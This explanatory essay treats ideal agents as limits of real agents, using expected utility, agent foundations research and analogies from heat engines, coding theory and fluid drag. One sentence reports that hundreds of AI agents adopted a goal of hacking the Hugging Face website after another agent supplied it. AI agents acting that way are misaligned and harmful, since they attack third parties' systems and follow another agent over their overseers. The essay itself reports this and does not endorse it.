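# Ideal agents as limiting cases of real agents

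## What an ideal agent is, and why anyone studies one

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions, and can usefully be described as pursuing goals. An ideal agent does this as well as possible by some stated standard: it uses all the evidence it has and never takes an action when a better one is available. No real agent is ideal, because people forget and contradict themselves, animals act on habit, and every program has to stop calculating at some point. Researchers in agent foundations, the part of AI safety that tries to work out mathematically what an agent is, still study ideal agents. Many do so because they think humans, organisms and machines approach the ideal much as a sequence of numbers approaches its limit.

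### One decision in numbers

A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Somebody is about to go for a long walk and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. She gives rain a probability of 0.6. Her *utility function*, which is a number for each outcome representing how strongly she prefers it, puts 10 on staying dry with her hands free, 5 on staying dry with an umbrella to lug about, and 0 on getting wet. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

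- Taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leaving it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she takes it. Now suppose she looks out of the window first, and that the sky is clear on 30% of the mornings before rain and on 90% of the mornings before a dry day. Before she looks, there are four possibilities: rain after a clear sky (0.18), rain after clouds (0.42), a dry day after a clear sky (0.36) and a dry day after clouds (0.04). *Bayesian updating*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains it, means setting the probability of every possibility that the new evidence excludes to zero and scaling up the rest until they sum to 1. If the sky is clear, 0.18 and 0.36 remain. Dividing each by their sum, 0.54, gives a probability of one third for rain. Leaving the umbrella is now worth about 6.7 and taking it is worth 5, so she leaves it. If there are clouds,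 the probability of rain rises to about 0.91 and she takes the umbrella.

A *policy* is a rule that determines which action an agent takes after each possible history of observations. With two kinds of sky and two actions, the walker has four possible policies. *Regret* is how much less a policy achieves than the best possible one.

| Policy | Expected utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Take it under clouds, leave it under a clear sky | 5.9 | 0 |
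| Always take it | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Always leave it | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Leave it under clouds, take it under a clear sky | 3.1 | 2.8 |

An ideal agent in this tiny world follows the policy in the top row. The others stand at measurable distances from it.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Why should expected utility be the standard? The classical answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, a lottery being any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives its four axioms in plain terms:

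- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities never abruptly reverses a preference.
- Independence: if one mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion, the agent's preference between them stays as it was.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. We can therefore represent the agent as maximising expected utility.

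The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. The walker's utilities of 0, 5 and 10 could be replaced by 32, 41 and 50, but not by 2, 4 and 8, even though those numbers rank the three outcomes in the same order. With 2, 4 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. The original walker would give up a sure umbrella for a gamble between getting wet and staying dry with free hands only if her chance of the good outcome were better than one half, while a walker with the other utilities would accept any chance better than one third. Utilities represent which risks somebody would accept, so one could in principle infer them from her choices.

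The theorem concerns what an agent prefers, not how it arrives at those preferences, so any conclusion about what goes on inside the agent needs a further argument. A walker who has never heard of probability and simply follows a family saying, "clear sky, no umbrella", scores 5.9, the same as the ideal agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the general form of this worry from several philosophers: an agent can be representable by a probability function and a utility function without having them, and the same preferences can also be represented as those of somebody with incoherent beliefs who fails to maximise expected utility.

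Not everyone accepts the axioms as the standard of rationality. Warren Quinn's self-torturer wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each imperceptibly more painful than the last, and gets $10,000 for every step up. Each step looks worth taking, yet he may reasonably prefer setting 0 to the agony of setting 1,000, even with the money. His preferences then form a circle, and it is not obvious that he is irrational at any point on it. Maximising expected utility remains the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but rival theories have developed in response to four problems: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

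### Ideal by what standard, and under what constraints

The walker can follow the policy worth 5.9 only because she is allowed to look at the sky. If she has to pack the night before, her best policy is to always take the umbrella, which is worth 5. A walker who does so is ideal among people who cannot see the sky. Which agent is ideal therefore depends on what an agent may observe, how long it may think and which environments it has to cope with.

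In *Ideal agent*, a page on the wiki of the agent foundations research group Dovetail, Alex Altair concludes that there is no single ideal agent, because the ideal can be defined in several ways. (*About this wiki* lists him as the author of all the wiki's pages at the time he started it.) The ideal computable agent does the best that any program can with no limit on its running time. The ideal polynomial-time agent is the best whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. One can also ask what maximises utility given a simplified model of the world. Altair adds that it is not yet clear which versions will help with AI safety.

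Limits on computation matter because the amount an unconstrained ideal agent needs grows so quickly. With one look at the sky, the walker had four possible policies. If she goes out on ten successive days, and each day's choice may depend on every sky she has seen so far, the number of policies has 616 digits. She can avoid listing them all by planning backwards from the last day, but the number of possible histories still doubles with each added day. Levine calls the assumption of unbounded computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture, since exact Bayesian updating takes a great deal of computation and the space of possible futures is exponentially large.

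With a constraint in place, there may be no best agent. Altair compares this to the rational numbers below pi. Numbers such as 3.1, 3.14 and 3.141 get ever closer to pi, but there is no greatest one. Similarly, no program can reach an ideal such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, and there may be no program that comes closest to it. Speaking of *the* ideal computable agent may therefore be misleading, because even a clear constraint can allow an endless series of better agents. Bounded optimality avoids this problem because its standard is the best program that one particular machine can run, and a finite machine has room for only finitely many programs.

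Even with unlimited computing power, what an ideal agent does also depends on its decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 90% of the time puts $1 million in a closed box if she expects you to take only that box, and nothing if she expects you to take an open box containing $1,000 as well. Evidential decision theorists treat your choice as evidence about her prediction. If she is 90% accurate whichever way you choose, they value taking only the closed box at $900,000 on average and taking both at $101,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both leaves you $1,000 richer in either case. Both camps maximise expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating it.

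### The argument for studying ideal agents

The case for the whole enterprise comes mainly from Altair and from two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where much of agent foundations began: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. None of them sets it out as a list of premises. Reconstructed from their writings, it runs like this:

1. An ideal agent can be defined.
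2. Real agents lie at various distances from the ideal, and some of them move towards it.
3. What holds of the ideal holds roughly of agents near it.
4. The ideal is easier to analyse than real agents are.

Therefore, studying the ideal informs us about real agents.

Those who care mostly about AI add a further premise:

5. Powerful AI will lie nearer the ideal than organisms do.

Altair thinks ideal behaviour is relatively easy to define as attaining the maximum expected utility. He also wants to define an ideal *structure*, an algorithm built from a world-model, a representation of values and a planner that maximises utility by construction. He considers the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem insufficient for this because it covers only a collection of separate choices, not even behaviour over time.

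Agents lie at various distances from the ideal by definition if we follow Altair, who suggests in Dovetail's *Agent* that it is often easiest to define a type of ideal agent first and then define an agent as something some distance away from it. That some agents *move towards* the ideal is a factual claim, which Yudkowsky argues for in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, on Arbital, an explanatory site to which he contributed. Suppose somebody prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi each time. After three rides she is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. She may notice this and stop, or, if she is an AI system, her programmers may notice. Any process that improves an agent can be expected to remove losses this obvious, whether or not anybody involved has heard of the axioms. Yudkowsky grants that perfect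 coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, so he claims only that the incoherences easy enough for a human to predict will disappear.

The argument depends most on the step from the ideal agent to its neighbours, and that step has the least support. The ideal walker looks at the sky and acts on what she sees. The walker who comes second in the table, with a regret of 0.9, always takes her umbrella and never looks. So the agent nearest to the ideal completely lacks one of its most striking properties. Anyone who relies on premise 3 has to say which properties carry over to nearby agents, and what kind of nearness is needed for that.

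Altair has tried to say it for one property. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* he imagines a score between 0 and 1 for how much agent structure a policy has, with 1 for an ideal agent. The theorem he would like has the form

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

where π is the policy, t is how long it has run, δ is how far its performance falls short of the ideal, and n is an upper limit on the length of its description. The hope is that ε shrinks to nothing as the run gets longer and the shortfall smaller. The limit on length is there to exclude giant look-up tables, which list an action for every possible history and can copy any behaviour with no structure to speak of. Altair is frank that this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of the terms lack definitions, and that there may be policies with perfect performance and no agent structure whatever. He takes that possibility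 seriously enough to see an upside in it: if the idea turns out false, he writes in Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, then there can be reliable, capable systems that are not agents inside and are less dangerous for it.

A proof would in any case cover only half of what premise 3 needs, by showing that nearly ideal performance implies nearly ideal structure. Someone would still have to show that nearly ideal structure leads to the consequences people fear, and in Dovetail's *Agents are dangerous* Altair concedes that it is very unclear how having only approximate agent structure affects the range of things a system can optimise. This matters for his own programme because one of the bets in Dovetail's *Our research agenda* is that much of the difference between safe and unsafe AI comes down to general properties of a system's architecture, including how close it is to an ideal agent's.

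One reason to study the ideal is that it is easier to analyse. Yudkowsky uses the term *unbounded analysis* for working out how one would solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to do it on real computers. He acknowledges two drawbacks. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes survive longer, and results from unrealistic set-ups may not carry over to realistic ones. Soares, setting out MIRI's approach, defends it with the example of probability theory. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but engineers who know the theory can check, for instance, whether their system gives some hypothesis a prior probability of zero, in which case no amount of evidence will lead the system to accept it. This is the most modest version of the argument, and therefore the hardest to attack, because it depends very little on premises 2 and 3. The concepts are useful to a designer even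 if no real system ever comes close to the ideal.

Altair also works with ideals because the agents he worries about do not exist yet. In *Agent foundations* he writes that he cannot experiment on powerful agents, and that current AI models do not display what he wants to understand. In a long reply beneath the post, a commenter objects that humans and current models are both available to study, and that the theory should mainly work out in which respects humans resemble agents and in which they do not. The objection is a good one, and it has become harder to maintain that we can learn nothing about agents from existing systems. Levine, writing in September 2026, describes how hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face that July after another AI agent supplied it.

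### Designing one agent, describing all of them

People disagree about theories of agents partly because they want different things from them. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, John Wentworth, an independent researcher in the field, separates two aims. The first is to *design* an agent, which requires only one design that works. The typical result is an existence proof, which presents a system with certain desirable properties. These properties should be as strong as possible, even if most agents in the world lack them. The second aim is to *describe* the agents that already exist, which requires proving that every system with certain properties must also have a certain form. Such results have to start from properties that real agents plausibly have, which will usually be weak.

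His example is logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor sets a price for each statement, as if it were a share, and revises the prices as proofs come in. By definition, no trader who computes in polynomial time and risks a bounded amount can make unlimited profits against those prices. Wentworth considers this a major step forward for designing agents, because it shows that a reasoner with finite resources can eventually have sane beliefs about logic. It is nearly useless for describing real agents, because bacteria and cats probably don't contain logical inductors and, more debatably, neither do humans.

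The field's open problems divide in the same way. The question of how an agent can safely hand its goals on to a successor matters mainly to designers. Describers ask how to detect an agent in a physical system and work out what it wants. They also ask Altair's question, whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure. Altair says he is not trying to find out how to build the perfect agent, although the ideal agent marks the top of his scale. Both groups care about how an agent can model a world that contains it. Wentworth came to the subject wanting to describe organisms, neural networks and markets, and he suspects that many of his disagreements with researchers at MIRI come from their leaning towards design.

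The two aims also draw on different premises. A designer needs the ideal to be definable and easier to analyse. She needs only a local version of premise 3, that the shortcuts she takes to make her own system run don't destroy the properties she proved for the ideal one. She doesn't need facts about agents she didn't design, such as cats. A describer needs real agents to be at measurable distances from the ideal. She also needs a far stronger version of premise 3, that the ideal's properties survive, at least roughly, across a whole population of agents that nobody designed with the theory in mind.

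Forecasts about powerful AI fall on the describer's side, even though AI systems are artefacts, because engineers do not write out an AI agent's model of the world. As Levine notes, the agent learns it in training. Anyone who uses the ideal agent to predict what such systems will do is therefore describing agents that do not exist yet and that nobody designed in the relevant sense. Such a forecaster has to defend premises 2 and 3, and also the claim that training will bring these systems closer to the ideal than evolution brought any animal.

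## What a limiting case is, and when it tells us about real things

Whether training brings an AI system closer to the ideal agent than evolution brought any animal depends on what "closer" means and on whether things close to an ideal resemble it, which they often don't. Mathematicians have exact definitions for approaching a limit, and physicists and engineers have used limits to understand real objects for about two centuries.

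A *sequence* has a first member, a second, a third and so on without end. The members may be numbers, shapes, engines or agents. A *distance* is a rule that assigns a number to any two members, and that number is zero if they are identical. Something is the *limit* of the sequence if, however small a tolerance one picks, the members eventually come within that distance of it and stay there. For example, the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... have the limit 0, although none of them is 0. If the tolerance is 0.001, every fraction from the thousandth onwards is within it.

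The *rate of convergence* is how fast the distance to the limit shrinks, and in practice it can matter more than the limit itself. If the distance after n steps is 1/2ⁿ, ten steps are enough to get within a thousandth of the limit. If the distance is 1/n, it takes a thousand steps, and if it is 1/√n, it takes a million.

The choice of distance measure matters too. For example, a staircase of equal steps can run from the bottom left corner of a square with 1-metre sides to the top right. With a thousand steps, no point on the staircase is more than a millimetre from the diagonal, and with a million, no point is more than a thousandth of a millimetre away. As the steps get smaller, the staircase approaches the diagonal in position but not in length. It always runs 1 metre across and 1 metre up, so it is 2 metres long, while the diagonal is about 1.41 metres long. Similarly, the claim that real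 agents approach the ideal has no definite meaning until we specify how to measure the distance between them.

### Limit properties and limit systems

John Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates two things that scientists do when they simplify. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the thing under study. An *idealisation* is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. Take a stone that falls from rest through thin air. Its speed after t seconds is

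v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction. "The speed is roughly gt" is an approximation. If we go on to imagine another stone that falls through a vacuum at a speed of exactly gt, we have an idealisation. We can always return to the approximation by forgetting about the imaginary stone, but the opposite move can fail. A colony of bacteria grows almost exponentially, and the formula fits better the larger the colony gets, because bacteria come in whole numbers and the rounding matters less and less. A colony of infinitely many bacteria, however, does not grow exponentially. For such a colony the formula merely equates infinity with infinity.

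Norton calls the value that a property tends to along a sequence a *limit property*, and the system at the end of the sequence, if there is one, a *limit system*. The limit system does not always have the limit property, as he shows with the ratio of surface area to volume in three growing shapes.

| Shape | The ratio tends to | Limit system | Ratio of the limit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule of radius 1, ever longer | 2 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
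| Ellipsoid of radius 1, ever longer | 3π/4 ≈ 2.36 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
| Sphere, ever larger | 0 | None | – |

The capsule is a cylinder of length a and radius 1 with a hemisphere on each end. Its surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3, so its ratio of surface area to volume exceeds the infinite cylinder's ratio of 2 by 4/(3a + 4). At a length of 10 the ratio is 2.12, and at 100 it is 2.01. The infinite cylinder is therefore a good stand-in for a long capsule, and the formula gives the error for any length.

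The ellipsoid is formed by stretching a ball of radius 1 in one direction. If a is half its length, its volume is 4πa/3 and its surface area approaches π²a, so the ratio of surface area to volume tends to 3π/4. The shape approaches the same infinite cylinder as before, but the cylinder has a different ratio. This is because the ellipsoid narrows along its whole length, however long it is, whereas the capsule narrows only at its ends, which make up a smaller and smaller share of it as it grows. Anyone who used the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would be 15% too low, and lengthening the ellipsoid would not remove the error. The sphere's ratio is 3/r, which tends to 0 as the radius r grows. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of 0, since all its points would have to lie infinitely far from the centre and space has no such points.

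Norton's main examples come from physics. One is a row of masses, each joined to its neighbours by springs. A finite row at rest stays at rest, but Newton's laws also allow an infinite row at rest to start moving without a cause, gaining energy that has no source. This is possible because we can choose a motion for two neighbouring masses that starts from rest very gently, then calculate how the third must move to push the second that way, how the fourth must move to push the third, and so on along the row. In a finite row the calculation breaks down at the last mass, which has no further neighbour to push it, but an infinite row has no last mass. So every finite row conserves energy, but the infinite row need not. Physicists who work with infinite systems add conditions to rule out such behaviour, and they know which conditions to add because they know how finite systems behave.

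Norton concludes that limit systems are dispensable at best, because a limit system adds nothing to the limit properties if it agrees with them and misleads if it doesn't. Some philosophers of physics disagree, holding that only an infinite system can explain phase transitions such as boiling, because the relevant quantities jump abruptly only in an infinite system. Fraser lists Jeremy Butterfield, Craig Callender and Tarun Menon on Norton's side. They think the infinite system is useful only because of features it shares with large finite ones.

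An ideal agent is a limit system, or at least a candidate for one. Agent foundations uses it in the riskier direction, inferring the properties of other agents from those of the ideal. Norton can call the infinite cylinder dispensable because he has already worked out how the ratio behaves as capsules get longer. People who study ideal agents mostly have no such results for agents as they get better. They start from the ideal because it is the only member of the family they can analyse. The same inference happens to work for capsules, but it always gives the wrong answer for ellipsoids.

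### Heat engines

Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 that any engine that turns heat into work has an upper limit on its efficiency. An engine that takes in heat at a temperature T_h and gives off waste heat at a lower temperature T_c, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of the heat into work. The coal-fired power station at West Thurrock in England ran between 565 °C and 25 °C, or 838 and 298 degrees above absolute zero, so its limit was 64%. Its actual efficiency was 36%.

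To reach Carnot's efficiency, an engine has to take in heat while its working fluid is exactly as hot as the furnace. But heat flows only from hotter things to cooler ones, and the smaller the difference, the slower the flow. As an engine approaches Carnot's efficiency, each cycle therefore takes longer and its power falls toward zero. Norton's *Infinite idealizations* adds that we should think of processes that take an arbitrarily long but finite time, not an infinite time. An engine that needed infinite time for a cycle would never complete one. In terms of the three shapes, Carnot's efficiency is like the zero of the growing sphere, a limit property that no limit system has, and engineers have never needed an engine that has it.

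They did need to know what to expect of an engine that has to deliver power. Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn, two physicists at the University of British Columbia, gave an answer in *Efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power output* (1975). Suppose the only losses come from the flow of heat into and out of the working fluid, at rates proportional to the differences in temperature. Let x be the temperature of the fluid when it gives off heat divided by its temperature when it takes heat in. The efficiency is then 1 − x, and in a simple version of the model the power is

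P = K(1 − x)(T_h − T_c/x)

where K depends on how well the walls conduct heat. At x = T_c/T_h the efficiency is Carnot's and the power is zero. At x = 1 the fluid does not cool down between taking heat in and giving it off, so the heat passes straight through and the power is zero again. The power is greatest in between, at x = √(T_c/T_h), which means that the efficiency at maximum power is 1 − √(T_c/T_h). According to UBC, where the pair worked, a journal first rejected the paper as "correct but of no interest". Two other researchers had published the formula in 1957, in Russian and in French, without attracting much attention.

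Curzon and Ahlborn compared their formula with three working power stations:

| Power station | Carnot's ceiling | Efficiency at maximum power | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Thurrock, England (coal) | 64% | 40% | 36% |
| CANDU, Canada (nuclear) | 48% | 28% | 30% |
| Larderello, Italy (geothermal) | 32% | 18% | 16% |

The corrected figures are far closer to the observed efficiencies than Carnot's are, although three power stations are a small sample. The Canadian station is more efficient than the formula predicts, and newer plants exceed the prediction by more. *CURZON-AHLBORN VIRKNINGSGRADEN*, a Danish text on the formula, includes the Avedøre station of 2003, with a predicted efficiency of 41% and an observed efficiency of 52%.

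This is consistent with the formula, which gives the efficiency at maximum power, not the highest possible efficiency. At West Thurrock's temperatures, an engine that obeys the equation above can reach 45% instead of 40% by giving up only about 2% of its maximum power, and 52% by giving up about 17%. Since fuel costs money, an operator has good reason to run the engine below maximum power. *Maximum Efficiency of Low-Dissipation Heat Engines at Arbitrary Power* (2016) proves something similar for a broader class of engines, in which the wasted work is inversely proportional to the time that each stage takes. Near maximum power, a tiny reduction in power gives a comparatively large gain in efficiency, and as the power goes to zero, the best possible efficiency rises to Carnot's value. These engines therefore approach the limit, and doubling the time a stage takes halves the work it wastes.

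The correction depends on where the waste occurs. In *Efficiency at maximum power of low dissipation Carnot engines* (2010), Massimiliano Esposito and colleagues recover Curzon and Ahlborn's formula when the hot and cold sides waste equally. If one side wastes much more than the other, the efficiency at maximum power can lie anywhere between two bounds, which for West Thurrock are about 32% and 48%. Carnot's ceiling holds for every engine regardless of these details, but it is a poor estimate of any particular engine's efficiency.

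### Messages over a noisy line

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with a similar result about communication. Suppose a line carries ones and zeros but flips 11% of them at random. The sender can protect a message by adding redundant bits, and the *rate* is the share of transmitted bits that carry the message itself. Shannon proved that every line has a *capacity*, C, and that at any rate below C the sender can make errors as rare as they like by encoding long enough blocks of bits together. For this line C = 0.5, so the rate doesn't have to fall toward zero as errors become rarer.

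No real system can wait for an infinitely long block. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, show how much this costs. If the blocks are n bits long and the receiver may misread a fraction ε of them, the best possible rate is approximately

R ≈ C − √(V/n) · Q⁻¹(ε)

V is the *dispersion*, which measures how much the noise on the line varies by chance, and is 0.89 here. A normally distributed quantity has probability ε of being more than Q⁻¹(ε) standard deviations above its average. If one block in a thousand is misread, ε is 0.001 and Q⁻¹(ε) is 3.09.

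The formula is easier to understand by counting flips. In a block of 1,000 bits the line flips 110 on average, but one block in a thousand suffers 141 or more. A code that may fail only that often has to cope with 141 flips, or 14%, and a line that always flipped 14% would have a capacity of about 0.41. Longer blocks average out the luck:

| Bits in a block | Average flips | Flips the code must survive | Best rate |
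|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 | about 141 (14.1%) | about 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | about 1,197 (12.0%) | about 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 110,000 | about 110,967 (11.1%) | about 0.497 |

The shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes blocks four times as long. Polyanskiy and his co-authors prove upper and lower bounds on what any code can achieve, and find that their approximation, with one further small term, is excellent for this line once blocks are longer than about 200 bits. *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025) gives the same 1/√n penalty for various other kinds of channel, and *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024), an overview for engineers, recommends the approximation as designers' target.

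Finding codes that come near the limit took much longer than proving that they exist. Shannon showed that some code with blocks of length proportional to 1/δ² gets within δ of capacity, but not how to construct or decode one efficiently. In *Arıkan meets Shannon*, Guruswami, Riazanov and Ye construct codes with only slightly longer blocks and fast encoding and decoding.

Polyanskiy and colleagues also warn against measuring by the wrong limit. They looked at a family of practical codes whose rate gets closer to capacity as the blocks get longer. The rate stays a roughly constant fraction of the best possible rate for each length, which itself rises towards capacity. An engineer who compared these codes only with capacity would wrongly conclude that the longer ones are better designed. For the best codes of 2010, about half the gap to capacity came from the finite length of the blocks and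 the other half from the codes' own imperfections. Someone who measures AI systems against an ideal agent with unlimited computing power could make the same mistake, and credit a system's design for an improvement that came from a bigger computer.

### Endless tape and vanishing friction

Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer has an endless tape to write on. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program run on such a machine, whether it will eventually stop. This result doesn't hold for real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop.

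Turing's machine is a useful idealisation, although no real computer has its unlimited tape. A program that stops uses only a finite stretch of tape, so a real computer with enough memory does exactly what Turing's machine does. Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether a program will stop is also still a sensible guide. We could in principle tell whether a program on a real computer will stop by waiting through as many steps as the computer has possible states, but even with one kilobyte of memory that number has 2,467 digits. Turing's machine has a property that real computers lack, but we understand the discrepancy precisely and can see that it makes no practical difference.

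A fluid with no viscosity, by contrast, is a limiting case that misleads us about drag in real fluids. Viscosity is a fluid's internal friction, and it is very low in air and water. In the middle of the eighteenth century, Jean le Rond d'Alembert left it out of the equations and deduced that a steady stream would exert no drag on a body. Real streams do exert drag, as anyone can feel by putting a hand out of a moving car, and the drag does not vanish as the viscosity approaches zero. Engineers express the drag on a ball as a multiple of the pressure of the oncoming stream on its cross-section. That multiple stays at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 while the viscosity falls by a factor of about a hundred. It drops at still lower viscosities but does not go to zero.

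Ludwig Prandtl found the explanation in 1904. However low the viscosity, the fluid in contact with the ball sticks to it. The speed changes across a thin layer between this stationary fluid and the stream, steeply enough for friction to matter despite the low viscosity. Behind the ball, this layer comes away from the surface and leaves a churning wake, which causes most of the drag. Mathematicians call a limit *singular* when the behaviour at zero differs from the behaviour arbitrarily near zero, as it does here. Viscosity multiplies the term with the highest derivative in the equation, so setting it to zero removes that term, and we can then no longer require the fluid to stick to the ball.

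Users of d'Alembert's theory could not have seen from the theory alone that it gets drag wrong. It was elegant and consistent, and air is very nearly frictionless. For heat engines and noisy lines, researchers had proved that real systems approach the limit in the property of interest. They also knew how fast, and they had a correction term for the remaining gap. Without such results, a limit may match the systems that approach it, as the infinite cylinder matches long capsules, or it may not, as with long ellipsoids. Inspecting the limit alone doesn't show which is the case.

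These successes concern only a single number, the efficiency of an engine or the rate of a code, and leave the inner workings almost entirely open. Steam turbines, jet engines and petrol engines go through different cycles, yet all obey Carnot's bound. Codes that come close to capacity may have little in common in their construction. In both fields, we can know that a device is within a few per cent of the limit without knowing what is inside it.

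### Three ways for an agent to be close to the ideal

An agent is close to the ideal *in performance* if its regret is small. It is close *in behaviour* if it would choose the same action as the ideal agent in nearly all the situations it is likely to meet. It is close *in structure* if it has nearly the same internal parts, connected in nearly the same way.

The walker with the umbrella shows how far these can diverge. The ideal walker takes it on the 46% of mornings when she sees clouds and leaves it at home on the 54% when the sky is clear. A neighbour who always takes an umbrella therefore matches her on 46% of mornings, and one who never does matches her on 54%. The second neighbour is closer to the ideal in behaviour but further from it in performance, with a regret of 1.9 against 0.9, because his mistakes leave him soaked, while the first neighbour's only leave her carrying an umbrella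 she doesn't need. A third, hypothetical neighbour looks at the sky, updates his beliefs perfectly and compares every policy, but has a minus sign in front of his utility function. His structure is ideal apart from that symbol, yet he chooses the worst policy available, leaving the umbrella at home under clouds and carrying it under a clear sky.

Nearly ideal behaviour guarantees nearly ideal performance if the loss from any one mistake is capped. If an agent departs from the ideal on at most 1% of occasions, and no departure loses more than 10 units of utility, its expected loss is at most 0.1 units per occasion. But the cap has to cover all the later consequences of a mistake, and in many environments no reasonable cap exists. For example, a driver who does exactly what an ideal driver would for forty years, except for one second, can cause a fatal crash in that second.

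In the other direction the guarantee fails even in the mildest circumstances. Consider a chooser who has two options, one better than the other by Δ units of utility, and who picks the better one with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))

Economists and psychologists know this as the logit rule. The number β measures the chooser's precision. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and as β grows she becomes more and more reliable. She picks the worse option with probability 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)) and then loses Δ, so her expected loss is Δ/(1 + e^(βΔ)). If the options are nearly equal, she loses little because there is little to lose. If they are very unequal, she hardly ever errs. The worst case lies in between, at a gap of about 1.28/β, where she picks the better option 78% of the time and loses about 0.28/β on average. Her expected loss in a single choice can never exceed that. For β = 10 the numbers are:

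| Gap between the options | Probability of picking the better one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.2% | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.027 |
| 1 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

The chooser's performance provably approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/β, with a bound that holds whatever the options are. For any fixed gap in value between two options, her choices also approach the ideal as β grows. But for any fixed β, however large, some gaps are so small that she chooses almost at random, whereas an ideal chooser would always take the better option, even if it were better by a billionth.

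In a world full of near-ties, an agent can lose almost nothing and still act differently from the ideal agent nearly half the time. That difference hardly matters to the agent, but it may matter to other people. Suppose a delivery robot cares only about speed, and two routes are almost equally fast, but one crosses a playground. The robot's excellent performance doesn't help us predict whether it will cross the playground. The logit rule also doesn't describe an agent's internal structure. An agent that calculates everything but makes errors in carrying out its choices could follow the rule, and so could one that acts from habit and calculates nothing.

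We can make the noisy chooser approach the ideal by increasing β, much as we slow down an engine or lengthen a block. For organisms, people and AI systems, it is less clear which quantity plays the role of β. It might be generations of natural selection, years of practice, hours of training or the amount of computing power. Anyone who argues that such agents approach the ideal has to say which quantity grows, because the limit may depend on it. For example, a robot that gets more and more time to think but keeps the same mistaken map approaches the best plan according to that map, which may not be the best plan for its actual surroundings.

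Altair's comparison of programs with the rational numbers below pi, on Dovetail's wiki, makes sense in this light. The lack of a best program is harmless by itself. There is no best code of finite length either, and engineers manage without one. The numbers 3, 3.1, 3.14 and so on are useful because they come as close to pi as one likes, and each further digit cuts the maximum possible gap to a tenth of what it was. The numbers 2.9, 2.99, 2.999 and so on are also below pi and have no greatest member, but they never get past 3. It takes a proof to establish which of these two lists an endless series of better and better programs resembles, and for Hutter's AIXI the answer depends on exactly how computable it is.

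Defenders of agent foundations often compare its ideal agents to the frictionless surfaces of elementary mechanics. In the discussion around Ammann (2023), *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, one defender argues that all modelling idealises, and that a subject that begins with frictionless surfaces can still describe the real world in its more sophisticated forms. Another participant compares agent foundations to non-Euclidean geometry instead, because it explores a strange alternative world in which agents know their own source code and predictors are perfect. This participant finds it surprising that so much in that world has a counterpart in ours. Someone objects in reply that such assumptions do not define the field, and that one of its major goals is to do without them.

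The comparison with mechanics is a fair description of how a science can begin, but it sets a demanding standard for what should come next, because mechanics includes a theory of friction. For the stone falling through air with k = 0.1 per second, the frictionless formula gives a speed about 5% too high after one second. Subtracting the next term, gkt²/2, reduces the error to about 0.2%. After ten seconds the frictionless speed is 58% too high, and after a hundred it is ten times the real speed, because the real stone stopped accelerating long before. The value of k determines how long a fall can last before the frictionless formula becomes a bad approximation.

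Researchers who study agents have comparable corrections for performance, but not for structure. The precision β plays the same role for the noisy chooser as k does for the stone, and for many learning algorithms there are theorems on how fast regret shrinks with experience. The term ε(t, δ, n) in the theorem that Altair hopes for would be a correction for structure, but nobody has yet found the function it stands for.

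## Solving the problem first with unlimited computing power

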